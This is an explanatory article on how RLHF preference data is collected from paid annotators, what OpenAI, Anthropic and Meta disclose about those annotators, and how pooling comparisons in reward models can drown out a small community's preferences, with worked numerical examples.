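# Crowdwork as a source of AI alignment data, and what it misses about smaller communities

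## How paid feedback trains a model, and what critics say it misses

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn language and facts from huge amounts of text. But much of how they respond comes from people whom developers pay to judge which of a model's answers are better. Developers then train the model to produce more of what those people preferred. This work is part of *alignment*, which here means training a model to behave as some person or group intends, and people disagree about whose intentions should count.

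The judgements, written answers and rules used in this training make up a model's *alignment data*. Critics say that these data miss what particular communities want from a model, and that the people who supply the data are unrepresentative and work under poor conditions. The substance of each objection depends on how workers' judgements are collected and used to train a model.

### From base model to assistant

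A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text, so it continues whatever words it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights, much like a badly copied web page. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, gives Bush's name and his dates in office in two sentences and stops.

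Both models had learned the fact, and the further training changed how they used it. Lambert attributes the question-and-answer format to an early stage in which the model imitates well-written answers, and much of the tone, warmth and layout to training on people's preferences. Imitation teaches a model what to write, one word or part of a word at a time. Preference training marks one whole answer as better than another, so it also teaches the model what to avoid.

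The usual method for the preference stage is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT, and later work treats its recipe as standard. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. These annotators came largely from the group whose preferences had trained the model, which biases the result somewhat in InstructGPT's favour. A separate group that had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, but the same vendors had recruited both groups.

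### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose someone types "How can I lose weight fast?" The developer wants the model to answer well, and has to say what "well" means.

So the developer writes guidelines for the people who will judge the answers. Lambert describes these as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. Ouyang and colleagues asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and prioritised helpfulness in the training data when these aims conflicted. Some developers also publish a general statement of how their models should behave. OpenAI explains one such statement in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), and acknowledges that the meaning of "helpful and safe" depends heavily on context and value judgements. Lambert points out that outsiders don't know exactly how such public documents translate into the instructions annotators receive. For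 the weight-loss prompt, the guidelines might reward accurate, practical detail.

Next the developer needs judges, and usually hires them through a vendor such as Scale AI, which recruits and manages them. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks narrowing down what they want, and the buyer discards a larger share of the early batches than of later ones.

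Several terms for the people involved overlap. An *annotator* is anyone who gives labels or comparisons, paid or not. A *data worker* is anyone paid to make, label or check data for AI, whether as an employee of an outsourcing firm or by the task. A *crowdworker* is a data worker who gets the work through an online platform, usually as a contractor and often for a fee per task. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses "data worker" more broadly to include people whose web pages end up in training data without their knowledge, but the narrower sense is more useful here. The *annotator pool* is everyone whose judgements go into one dataset.

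A model then writes the *candidate responses* that an annotator chooses between. Developers prefer to use the model they are training, or a closely related one, because models have different habits and comparisons between a model's own answers are a better guide to improving it. Suppose answer A sets a daily calorie target and a weekly weigh-in, answer B offers a vaguer version of the same plan, and neither asks why the person is in a hurry. An annotator who thinks a good answer would start with that question can't show this by choosing A or B. This happens often because, by default, a model tends to write similar candidates. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that this similarity limits how well training can pick up even common human preferences.

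An annotator compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. The record of that choice is a *preference comparison*. Some interfaces also let the annotator mark how strong the preference is, for example on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly train only on which answer won. The winning answer may still be poor or even incorrect, because it only had to beat the alternatives shown. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine gave 36 comparisons. The annotators had to infer from the prompt what the user wanted, and they could not see the setting in which anyone would read the answer.

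The developer uses these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a score. Training adjusts the model until the chosen answers tend to score above the rejected ones. It can then score answers that no person has read. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected more than a million comparisons for this purpose from people applying the company's guidelines. In the standard design, the score depends only on the prompt and the answer, so it does not take into account who made the original judgements or, unless the prompt says, who is asking.

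The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from changing too much from its starting version. If annotators mostly favoured calorie targets, the model will tend to give calorie targets to people who ask about losing weight, wherever they are.

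Two variants are common. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the language model on the preference comparisons without a separate reward model. With *AI feedback*, a model makes the judgements in place of people, usually by following written principles. Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, draws a principle from a list and has a model decide which of two answers fits it better.

AI feedback is far cheaper than human feedback and has taken over much of the work. Lambert, in a revision of September 2026, calls the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models unknown, and reports that leading companies still regard their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. As a rule of thumb, a model's judgements vary less than people's but are more likely to lean in the same direction. The change does less than it seems to free a community with unusual wishes from other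 people's judgements, because somebody still writes the principles and the judging model still has to get its idea of "harmful" from somewhere.

### The same question in two places

The weight-loss prompt comes from *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026), which points out that the question calls for different answers in a medical advice forum and in a peer-support group. The facts about diet and the body are the same in both, but what an answer means and how it could hurt people depend on who is reading it. In a medical forum, answer A, with its calorie target, may be what readers came for. In a support group whose members are recovering from eating disorders, a calorie target could be the worst thing to post, and members may want a reply that first asks how the person is doing.

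Such a group is a *smaller community*, meaning one with shared norms that makes up a small share of a model's users. A language minority or a town can also be one. The community's *local objective* is what it wants from a model where that differs from the developer's general aims. The support group accepts "helpful and harmless" as an aim but disagrees about which answer fits it, and an annotator who sees the prompt without context cannot know that the group exists.

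Most groups can't easily submit their own comparisons either. Gerard and Volkova argue that RLHF, DPO and Constitutional AI all require someone to state preferences or principles explicitly. Many online communities lack the money or organisation to do that, and asking members to label answers raises ethical problems in some, such as those built around sensitive topics. Outsiders who label on a community's behalf may misrepresent its views.

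*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tests models at the level of the community, which lies between one standard for everybody and a separate model for each person. Its 12,149 test items come from 6,919 communities on the discussion site Reddit. In one task, a model reads a profile of a community and a post, then picks the reply that the community liked best from about four on average. Guessing would be right about a quarter of the time, and the best of 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, was right only 40% of the time. Across the benchmark, accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers.

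That last result fits the critics' account, but it could also arise because small communities leave less text behind, which gives a base model less to learn from before any annotator gets involved. The test also treats Reddit votes as a community's preference, although they reflect only the people who choose to vote, and the models it covers predate the strongest ones of late 2026. The result is decent evidence of a gap, but it doesn't show whether paid feedback caused it.

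### Three claims, three kinds of evidence

Peter and Devlin (2025) argue in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that alignment mirrors the preferences of a narrow group and imposes them on a wide range of users. This general criticism combines at least three claims. Any of them could be true while the others are false, and each would need a different fix.

One criticism is that the annotator pool is unrepresentative. Developers have sometimes admitted this; Ouyang and colleagues called their own team "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the models or feel their effects. But an unrepresentative pool does damage only if other people would have chosen differently. If patients, students and retired engineers all pick answer A, it doesn't matter which of them the vendor hired. The criticism therefore needs evidence that judgements vary with who is judging. If they do, the obvious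 fix is to recruit other people.

Critics also claim that guidelines and aggregation erase minority judgements even when the pool is representative. *Aggregation* combines many people's judgements into one label, score or rule. If a community makes up one in a thousand of a model's users, a random pool of 40 annotators has about one chance in 25 of including any of its members. A random pool of 1,000 will include one on average, and the other 999 will outvote that person on anything contentious. Guidelines can decide the outcome before judgements are combined, since an annotator who must reward practical detail has to prefer the calorie target.

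A reward model pools annotators' preferences even when only one annotator sees each comparison, because it has to fit a single set of scores to everyone's comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues say that most comparisons in their project were seen by only one annotator, to save money. They doubt that the average preference is always the right target, and suggest giving more weight to annotators from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. Peter and Devlin go further and object to the search for consensus itself, which they find even in several projects that set out to include more people. They think a model should preserve disagreement about values.

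The remaining claim is that the job itself shapes annotators' answers. Drawing on field studies of data work, Peter and Devlin report that heavy workloads and strict quality checks can leave annotators doing unpaid overtime when their work falls short. Under that pressure, annotators tend to put what they think the client expects before their own views. Ziems and colleagues likewise note that project managers and clients often decide which values an annotation project will favour. If this is right, hiring a more varied pool achieves little. A member of the eating-disorder group who takes the job will mark answer A as better because the guidelines require it and the pay depends on following them.

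Everyone in this debate treats the annotator's paid position as relevant. Ouyang and colleagues write that the preferences they collected were all influenced by the instructions, by the fact that the work was a paid job, and by who the client was. It is unclear how large this influence is, and Lambert lists whether professional crowdworkers follow their instructions or their own values as an open question in the field. Interviews can establish that workers feel pressure, but showing that the pressure changes the labels requires comparing labels made under different conditions.

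### What the annotators are there to do

All three claims depend on why developers ask annotators at all, which developers rarely state explicitly. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible roles. Annotators may *extend* the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time to decide, supply *evidence* about something the developers don't know, or hold *authority* as representatives of a public entitled to a say.

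The difference matters when an annotator and a developer disagree. If the annotator's job is to extend the developer's judgment, the developer can overrule the label without reconsidering, since the annotator has guessed wrong about what the developer wanted. If the job is to give evidence, the label is a reason for the developer to reconsider. If the annotators hold authority, the developer has a reason to accept their decision even while believing it is wrong, as people do with a vote they have lost.

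Coyne explains what each role means for running a project, and splits the evidence role in two because evidence about facts and evidence about a community's views require different people.

| Role of the annotators | Who belongs in the pool | A question that suits the role | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | As noise |
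| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this answer true? | Usually settle on one verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A cross-section of the community, or people who read it well | Would most people find this offensive? | Keep the share holding each view |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Should the system be able to produce this answer? | Settle it by a rule that people can accept as fair |

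The complaint that "the annotators are unrepresentative" means something different in each row. It doesn't apply to a project of extension, which needs annotators who think like the developers. A critic who dislikes the result should instead criticize the developers and their guidelines. InstructGPT was largely a project of this kind. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they selected annotators partly for agreement with the researchers.

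When annotators give evidence about facts, the problem with a narrow pool is that it can lack relevant knowledge, so the range of people in it matters much more than their proportions. Whether a calorie target can set back someone in recovery is a factual question, and people who have been through recovery may see the danger when nobody else does. A handful of them could be enough, even if that is far more than their share of the population. When the evidence concerns a community's views, an unrepresentative pool is like a bad poll, and the solution is better sampling. The right sample depends heavily on which community the developer has in mind, since even a perfect cross-section of all users would reveal almost nothing about the support group's views.

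When annotators are given the role of an authority, the complaint is about their legitimacy. Coyne argues that because nobody elected them, their only claim to obedience is that they were drawn at random and represent the public, however sensible their labels are. Coyne also argues that annotators can have authority over the developer they work for, just as independent agencies can supervise the governments that set them up. This comparison holds only as long as the developer doesn't interfere. By Coyne's own account, a developer destroys the independence that authority requires if it picks annotators for agreement, coaches them with worked examples or overrules them.

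The other two claims also depend on the project's purpose. An annotator who sets aside a private opinion to report what the client wants has spoiled the data if the project was seeking evidence or a public verdict, but has done the job properly if it was seeking extension. Likewise, discarding minority judgements as noise is sound practice for extension but a serious fault in a survey of opinion. So a study may show convincingly that annotators defer to clients, and a developer may reply that deference was the point. More data will not settle that disagreement, because it is about what the labels are for.

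In practice, the roles get mixed up. The InstructGPT instructions told annotators to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless." Coyne observes that an annotator could read this as a request for company policy, personal opinion or community standards. If annotators read it differently, the dataset mixes answers to different questions, which may partly explain why annotators often disagree. It is worse when a developer presents labels as the voice of experts or the public while keeping control over them. The annotators then appear responsible for harmful answers, although the developer made the decisions that mattered.

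Coyne proposes running separate projects for separate questions instead of collecting one all-purpose judgement. Checking whether a medication dose is correct would require evidence from people who know, while judging what counts as offensive would require evidence about community standards. A representative public would decide whether a model should take sides in a political controversy. This approach would cost more, and it leaves open how to weigh the results when they conflict.

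Coyne leaves the choice between an excited and a neutral tone mostly to the developer, whose product it is, but treats whether a tone is culturally appropriate as a question about what a community believes. A gentle reply to the weight-loss prompt that leaves out numbers could fit either category, and if the developer treats it as a matter of style, nobody will ask the support group about it.

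## What developers disclose about who gives feedback

To find out whether anyone like its members had ever judged a model's answers, the eating-disorder support group would have to start with what developers have published about their annotators. The fullest accounts date from 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each described how they had collected preference comparisons. Even these accounts vary widely in how much detail they include about the annotators.

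### OpenAI's 40 contractors

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. They kept the team small so they could work closely with it, and they answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room.

Candidates first took a screening test. The researchers had labelled a set of prompts and answers for sensitivity, meaning how likely they were to provoke strong negative feelings, and they checked how often each candidate's labels matched their own. They also compared each candidate's rankings of answers with theirs, graded candidates' written replies to delicate prompts, and asked which topics or cultural groups each person felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. They looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels and an average writing grade of six out of seven, then made the final choice by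 judgement.

Ouyang and colleagues explain that they included the question about cultural groups because they could not legally hire by demographic criteria and wanted a team that could collectively recognise offensive material about many groups. That is sensible for spotting slurs, but it helps the support group less, because its objection to a calorie target isn't about offensive speech. The rest of the test could even put such a group at a disadvantage, since a candidate who kept seeing danger where the researchers saw none would have scored worse. It would take an experiment to show how much such screening changes the labels.

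Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey about themselves. About 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American, which is only four, four and three people. The contractors who didn't answer may have been quite different.

Two annotators who judged the same answers agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for coin-flipping. Ouyang and colleagues call this quite high, and it matches the rate among researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries. But the same rate could come from two very different teams. In the first, everyone shares a single standard but makes mistakes on 16% of comparisons. Two people then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73 of the time. In the second, nobody makes mistakes, but 16% of the annotators hold a different standard and always choose the opposite answer.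 A random pair from this team also agrees about 73% of the time.

Labelers may disagree because some made mistakes or because a minority holds a different view, and averaging the labels would remove either one. To tell these apart, a developer needs several people's labels on the same items to see whether the same people keep dissenting together. InstructGPT's training data mostly lacked these repeated labels.

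Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their results depended on these particular annotators. The separate group that supplied no training data also had not taken the screening test, which makes its preference for InstructGPT somewhat more reassuring. In another experiment, the researchers divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and had the models predict the choices of the fifth. The models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose choices were in the training data.

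The small drop suggests that no group's tastes were far from the others'. But with about eight people in each group, one consistent dissenter would barely have moved the average. The comparison with GPT-3 was also easy to agree on, because almost anyone would prefer a model that follows instructions to one that often ignores them. Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree.

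"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" gives an unusually direct account of whose preferences the model learned. It lists the annotators, the researchers who wrote their instructions, and OpenAI's customers, whose prompts made up most of the data used for the comparisons. Customers joined from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which tilted the group towards the company's own networks. About 96% of the data was in English. A community could therefore be missing from the people who wrote the prompts as well as from those who judged the answers, and hiring different annotators would fix only part of the problem.

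### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic took a looser approach the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) write that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They hoped that varied intuitions and the "wisdom of the crowd" would serve as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

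Anthropic recruited workers from Upwork and from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a platform for small paid tasks. Its MTurk workers were based in the United States. It had also tried the international workforce, but judged the quality considerably lower based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. It chose its regular workers based on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. It did not select workers for agreement with its researchers, and later measured that agreement at only about 63%.

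In separate surveys, 28 of Anthropic's regular, or "select", workers and 115 people from its wider MTurk pool reported their demographics. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a review of developers' documents, describes Anthropic's annotators as 68% White, but that figure covers only the select group. Of the 115 respondents from the wider pool, 82% were White and one chose "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish".

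| | InstructGPT (19 replies) | Anthropic, select workers (28) | Anthropic, wider pool (115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| Black | 11% | 4% | 9% |
| Asian | 53% Southeast Asian, 5% East Asian | 11% | 3% |
| Hispanic or Latin American | 16% | 4% | 1% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| University or college degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |

Some people label far more than others, so a survey that counts each person once can't show whose judgements dominate the dataset. Early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the comparisons. Among the select workers, those from MTurk made up about half the group but usually supplied 80–85% of a week's comparisons. None of the developers published demographics weighted by output.

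The workers' freedom to interpret the aims also had limits. Anthropic's researchers discussed difficult cases with the select workers on Slack, and their detailed instructions asked for an assistant that was polite, honest and helpful in the way a friend or expert would be. According to these instructions, empathy may help someone who describes a difficult personal situation, but someone who asks for something practical wants a concise response without irrelevant questions. The weight-loss prompt, "How can I lose weight fast?", looks practical, so a worker following this advice could easily mark down the reply that the support group would want, which starts by asking how the person is doing.

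Bai and colleagues tried almost the same prompt on their finished model. When asked for help losing weight fast, it warned against rapid weight loss and recommended small goals, a meal plan and an exercise routine. Most readers would probably call that careful advice, even though the model assumed, without asking, that the person should be losing weight.

When Bai and colleagues asked their model whether two men should be allowed to marry, it replied with US law and US opinion polls. They attributed this US focus to training in English by US-based crowdworkers, but they didn't test that explanation. The English text used to train the base model could have had the same effect.

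### Llama 2's million comparisons

A year later, Meta reported 1,418,091 preference comparisons in *Llama 2*, more than eight times as many as in Anthropic's dataset, but published far less about their source. Chalkidis found no annotator count or demographics.

Meta does describe the task. Annotators wrote their own prompts and marked how much better the winning response was. They judged helpfulness and safety in separate batches with separate guidelines. The strength-of-preference ratings help explain why annotators disagree so often in projects like these. On Meta's helpfulness test, its helpfulness reward model predicted the annotators' choices 81% of the time when they had rated the winner significantly better, but only 55% when they had rated it negligibly better or were unsure. Many comparisons are close calls, and disagreement on those needn't reflect different values.

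Meta left out of its dataset every comparison in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed that people would prefer the safer response. This may have removed many careless judgments, but it also removed any considered objections to Meta's definition of "safe". Nobody outside the company can tell how many there were of either.

For Llama 2, Meta combined feedback from its own annotators with public datasets, including about a million comparisons from votes on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. It also trained its safety reward model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, some of which came from the wider MTurk pool. American crowdworkers whom Anthropic had recruited for an experiment therefore influenced what Meta's model treated as safe. When a developer reuses datasets like this, even a full description of its own annotators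 covers only some of the people whose judgements it used.

### What later documents leave out

Chalkidis searched the public documents of six model families, covering models released up to August 2025, for answers to ten questions about alignment data. Only the developers of GPT, Claude and Llama had ever published detailed accounts, and all three later gave less detail or stopped giving any.

| Model family | Early documents | Later documents |
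|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | Hiring, screening and survey for InstructGPT | Nothing further |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Hiring and survey for the 2022 dataset | A general statement about data work platforms |
| Llama (Meta) | Tests for people who wrote example answers | For Llama 4, a mention of data from vendors |
| Gemini (Google) | Attention to diversity of gender, age and ethnicity in "certain" data projects | Nothing further |
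| Gemma (Google) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Nothing | Nothing |

In a statement first published with Claude 3 in 2024, and in a similar one for Claude 4, Anthropic says it works with several platforms that are "responsible for engaging and managing data workers". The workers' tasks include choosing preferred answers, grading answers against various criteria and trying to provoke unsafe behaviour. Anthropic doesn't name the platforms or say how many workers there are. In 2022 its researchers knew their select workers well enough to discuss individual cases with them. Anthropic may know much less about who is judging its models when it leaves recruitment and management to several platforms.

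Chalkidis offers several explanations for the decline. Developers have turned their attention to reasoning and other new abilities, they may have had nothing new to report about human feedback, and models now produce much of the training data. Chalkidis thinks these factors matter more than commercial secrecy, without ruling secrecy out. The evidence can't really distinguish these explanations, because a company would publish the same thing whether it had nothing new to report or something to hide. The survey leaves out several developers, such as DeepSeek and the makers of the open model OLMo, so its findings describe the largest companies better than the whole field.

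*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a broader measure that scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from data to energy use. The average also fell, from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Among companies that appeared in both years, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

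Part of the drop comes from changes in how the researchers scored companies. They rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and compiled the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. In 2024 every company had to submit its own report, and companies that do so tend to score higher. IBM's result is more informative than the average because it shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business.

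Three of the 100 indicators concern human data work. They cover whether a company discloses its five largest sources of new human-made data, the instructions it gave the people who made the data, and those people's pay, location and labour protections. In the 2023 edition, every company was opaque about data labour. Some of the improvement in 2024 came from companies stating that they used no human labour to create training data, which earned them credit for openness but gave readers no information about annotators.

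These indicators, as defined, don't cover annotators' ages, ethnicities, languages or beliefs. A company could satisfy all three, and the support group still couldn't tell whether anyone in recovery had judged an answer about dieting. The index is much better suited to questions about working conditions than to questions about representation, so a critic interested in both would need to ask for different disclosures. Both reviews stop in 2025, so they don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

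### When a company's principles replace the crowd

People now do a smaller share of the judging, which makes the missing information harder to interpret. Chalkidis quotes Meta's report on Llama 3, where the company states that most of the training data is model-generated. The documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 don't explain whether or how the companies used human-collected data. Anthropic's statement about data workers lists choosing preferred answers among their tasks, which suggests that human comparisons still play some part. But it doesn't give the number of comparisons, which could be a few thousand or several million. Without that number, a critic can't tell how much an unrepresentative annotator pool could still affect a current model.

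Anthropic's first version of AI feedback replaced crowdworkers only in judging harm. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes training an initial model on crowdworkers' judgements of helpfulness, then using AI feedback to make it harmless. An ordinary request for diet advice probably falls under helpfulness. In Anthropic's earlier collection, comparisons about harm came from conversations in which workers deliberately tried to provoke the model, for example into helping with a bank robbery or using toxic language, so they wouldn't have included someone sincerely asking how to lose weight.

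Where written principles do replace human feedback, they have the advantage that people can read them. Anthropic argued with the release of Claude 2 that its constitution, the list of principles used in this training, gave the model explicit values, whereas human feedback had determined them implicitly. The support group can read a principle and object to it, which it can't do with the intuitions of 28 crowdworkers. By the time of Claude 3, Anthropic had also added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, which Chalkidis thinks most likely came from Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment in drafting principles with members of the public.

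The principles are also very general. Anthropic's constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged the model to consider non-Western perspectives. As with "helpful and harmless", a medical forum and the support group could accept every principle and still want opposite answers. The model doing the judging has to choose between those answers, and readers can't tell from the published principles how it will choose.

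OpenAI's Model Spec leaves a similar gap between general aims and particular answers. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported training its models to follow its own safety policies, so any objection to what those policies count as harm has to go to the company.

AI feedback changes the three criticisms in different ways. It largely answers the worry that annotators put the client's expectations before their own views, at least for judgements that no worker makes. It also removes the unrepresentative sample of workers, but replaces it with the people who write the principles, who are probably fewer and even less typical of the public. It doesn't help a minority like the support group, whose views would have disappeared when a developer pooled everyone's judgements, because nobody asked its members about the principles either. On balance, the critique still holds, but it now applies to the company instead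 of the crowd. It may be easier to press there, since a company can rewrite a principle much faster than it can recruit a representative workforce.

### The developers' reply

Developers can reply that the early papers never made the claim that critics attack. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group, and distinguished this from "any broader notion of 'human values'". Their stated goal was to show that the method could align a model to a particular group for a particular use. They also thought it impossible to satisfy everyone at once, and suggested models that different groups could adapt to their own values.

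Bai and colleagues likewise said that they were testing techniques and did not want to define good behaviour for everyone. They wrote that researchers alone shouldn't settle that question, and suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise might build a shared dataset of preferences. They also criticised the existing arrangement, in which private companies make these choices out of public view.

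This is a convincing defence of the papers, but less so of the products that followed. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that AI gained 1.2 billion users in three years, and an experiment's modest aims don't justify using the same kind of data to shape answers for that many people. Chalkidis also notes that the early papers discussed the problem of who should choose the aims, while later documents dropped it. Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen team have also made the less modest claim that their models reflect human values, which most developers in the survey avoid saying.

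Developers can also reply that guidelines were supposed to set the aims, so it matters little who applies them. This fits Meta's project and much of OpenAI's, where annotators extended the developers' own judgement, but not Anthropic's 2022 project so well, because the researchers deliberately left the main terms to the workers. Even OpenAI's guidelines left a good deal open, and OpenAI told annotators to use their best judgement when the criteria conflicted.

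The guidelines for InstructGPT's final evaluations also show how much a single instruction can determine. In borderline cases, annotators were to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them with the task. A good customer assistant gives people what they asked for, so someone who asks how to lose weight fast gets a plan. If this reply is right, the support group's disagreement is with whoever wrote that instruction, and the annotators' backgrounds hardly matter. The group would then need to read the guidelines, but in Chalkidis's survey only the InstructGPT project had published them as a full document.

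## What pooling does to a minority's preferences

Suppose the developer drew its annotators at random from everyone who uses the model. People like the members of the eating-disorder support group would then be in the pool in proportion to their share of users, but their preferences could still be lost when the developer fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons.

### One set of scores for everyone

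Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. It gives each answer a score, and the chance that someone chooses A over B depends only on d, the score of A minus the score of B:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This is the logistic function. When d is 0, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 0.2 raises that to 55%, a lead of 1 to 73%, and a lead of 4 to 98.2%. After that the curve is almost flat, so a lead of 40 adds less than two percentage points.

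Training fits the reward model's scores to annotators' choices by minimizing a total loss. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability, implied by the current scores, that the annotator would pick the answer they did. If the dataset compares only two answers, A and B, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability of choosing A equals A's share of the wins. Since the calculation ignores who made each choice, a 60% win rate could mean that everyone leans slightly towards A, or that 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B.

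In principle, the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers should at least reflect how divided people are. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tested this on a widely used open reward model, using 150 pairs of answers. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The model's predictions correlated with those estimates at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer, but only at 0.57 for prompts with several. The test was small and relied on three people's guesses, but it suggests that real reward models track opinion less accurately where opinions differ.

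### A worked example

The prompt is again "How can I lose weight fast?", with A as the plan with a calorie target, but B is now a reply that first asks how the person is doing. Utility is how much an answer is worth to the person who gets it. For 92% of people, A is better by 0.2 units of utility. For the other 8%, who include people recovering from eating disorders, B is better by 4 units. Everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with their own utilities in place of the scores.

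| | Share of people | Utility of A minus B | How often they choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 92% | +0.2 | 55.0% |
| Minority | 8% | −4 | 1.8% |
| Everyone pooled | 100% | −0.136 on average | 50.7% |

A wins the pooled comparisons, so the reward model scores it about 0.03 higher than B. But B has the higher average utility. If everyone gets A instead of B, each person in the 92% majority gains 0.2 and each person in the 8% minority loses 4, twenty times as much, so average utility changes by 0.92 × 0.2 − 0.08 × 4 = −0.136.

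If the minority had far more at stake, the comparisons would barely change. Suppose B were better for them by 40 units instead of 4. The average gap in favour of B would grow from 0.136 to about 3, but A's share of the comparisons would fall only from 50.7% to 50.6%.

The size of the minority matters more. With the original utilities, B is the better answer on average once the minority exceeds 4.8% of people, but it doesn't win the pooled comparisons until the minority reaches 9.4%. Between those two figures, the reward model wrongly ranks A above B. Pooling isn't simple majority rule either. Above 9.4%, B wins even though about nine people in ten prefer A, because the majority is nearly indifferent and its members choose B 45% of the time.

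A lead this small is also hard to detect. A developer would need roughly 18,000 comparisons of this one pair to tell 50.7% from an even split with 95% confidence. Real datasets rarely repeat a pair that often, so the reward model has to generalise from similar pairs, and chance could easily decide which answer scores higher.

Even if A's lead is tiny, a model then trained with reinforcement learning only to maximise the score gives A to everyone, every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) make the same point with a split of 51% to 49% in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

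In practice, the penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens this effect. The trained model's odds of giving A are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(score gap ÷ penalty weight). If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives A 51% of the time with a penalty weight of 1, 57% with a weight of 0.1, and 95% with a weight of 0.01.

But the penalty also preserves the starting model's tendencies. Xiao and colleagues prove that this skews the result even when the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly. They replace the penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the model gives each answer about as often as the reward model predicts people would choose it. On two small language models, this reduced their measure of the mismatch between those two rates by 29% and 41%. For the weight-loss prompt, a perfect match would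 mean giving B to about half of all users at random, so about half of the people in recovery would still get a calorie target.

Calling A the wrong answer assumes that utilities are comparable between people and that average utility is the right standard. The first assumption may not hold, because in the Bradley-Terry model a preference of 4 units means only that someone chooses B 98% of the time, and a careful annotator might be that consistent without caring very much. An objection to the second is that 92% of people prefer A and the majority should get what it prefers. The support group would then be disputing majority rule, and better statistics wouldn't settle that disagreement.

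### Why pooled comparisons behave like a Borda count

Real prompts have many possible answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks these answers by their *Borda count*, which is an answer's average chance of beating each of the others. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below them. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

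As a result, the order of two answers can depend on a third. If the comparisons also include answer C, a crash diet that the majority rates 3 units below B and the minority rates level with A, then A wins 71.6% of its comparisons and B wins 72.4%. B now gets the higher score, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. The minority strongly prefers B to C but is indifferent between A and C, which gives B extra wins. A different third answer could have hurt B instead. Since a model usually writes the candidate responses, the kinds of answers it tends to write can affect whether a minority's preference changes the outcome.

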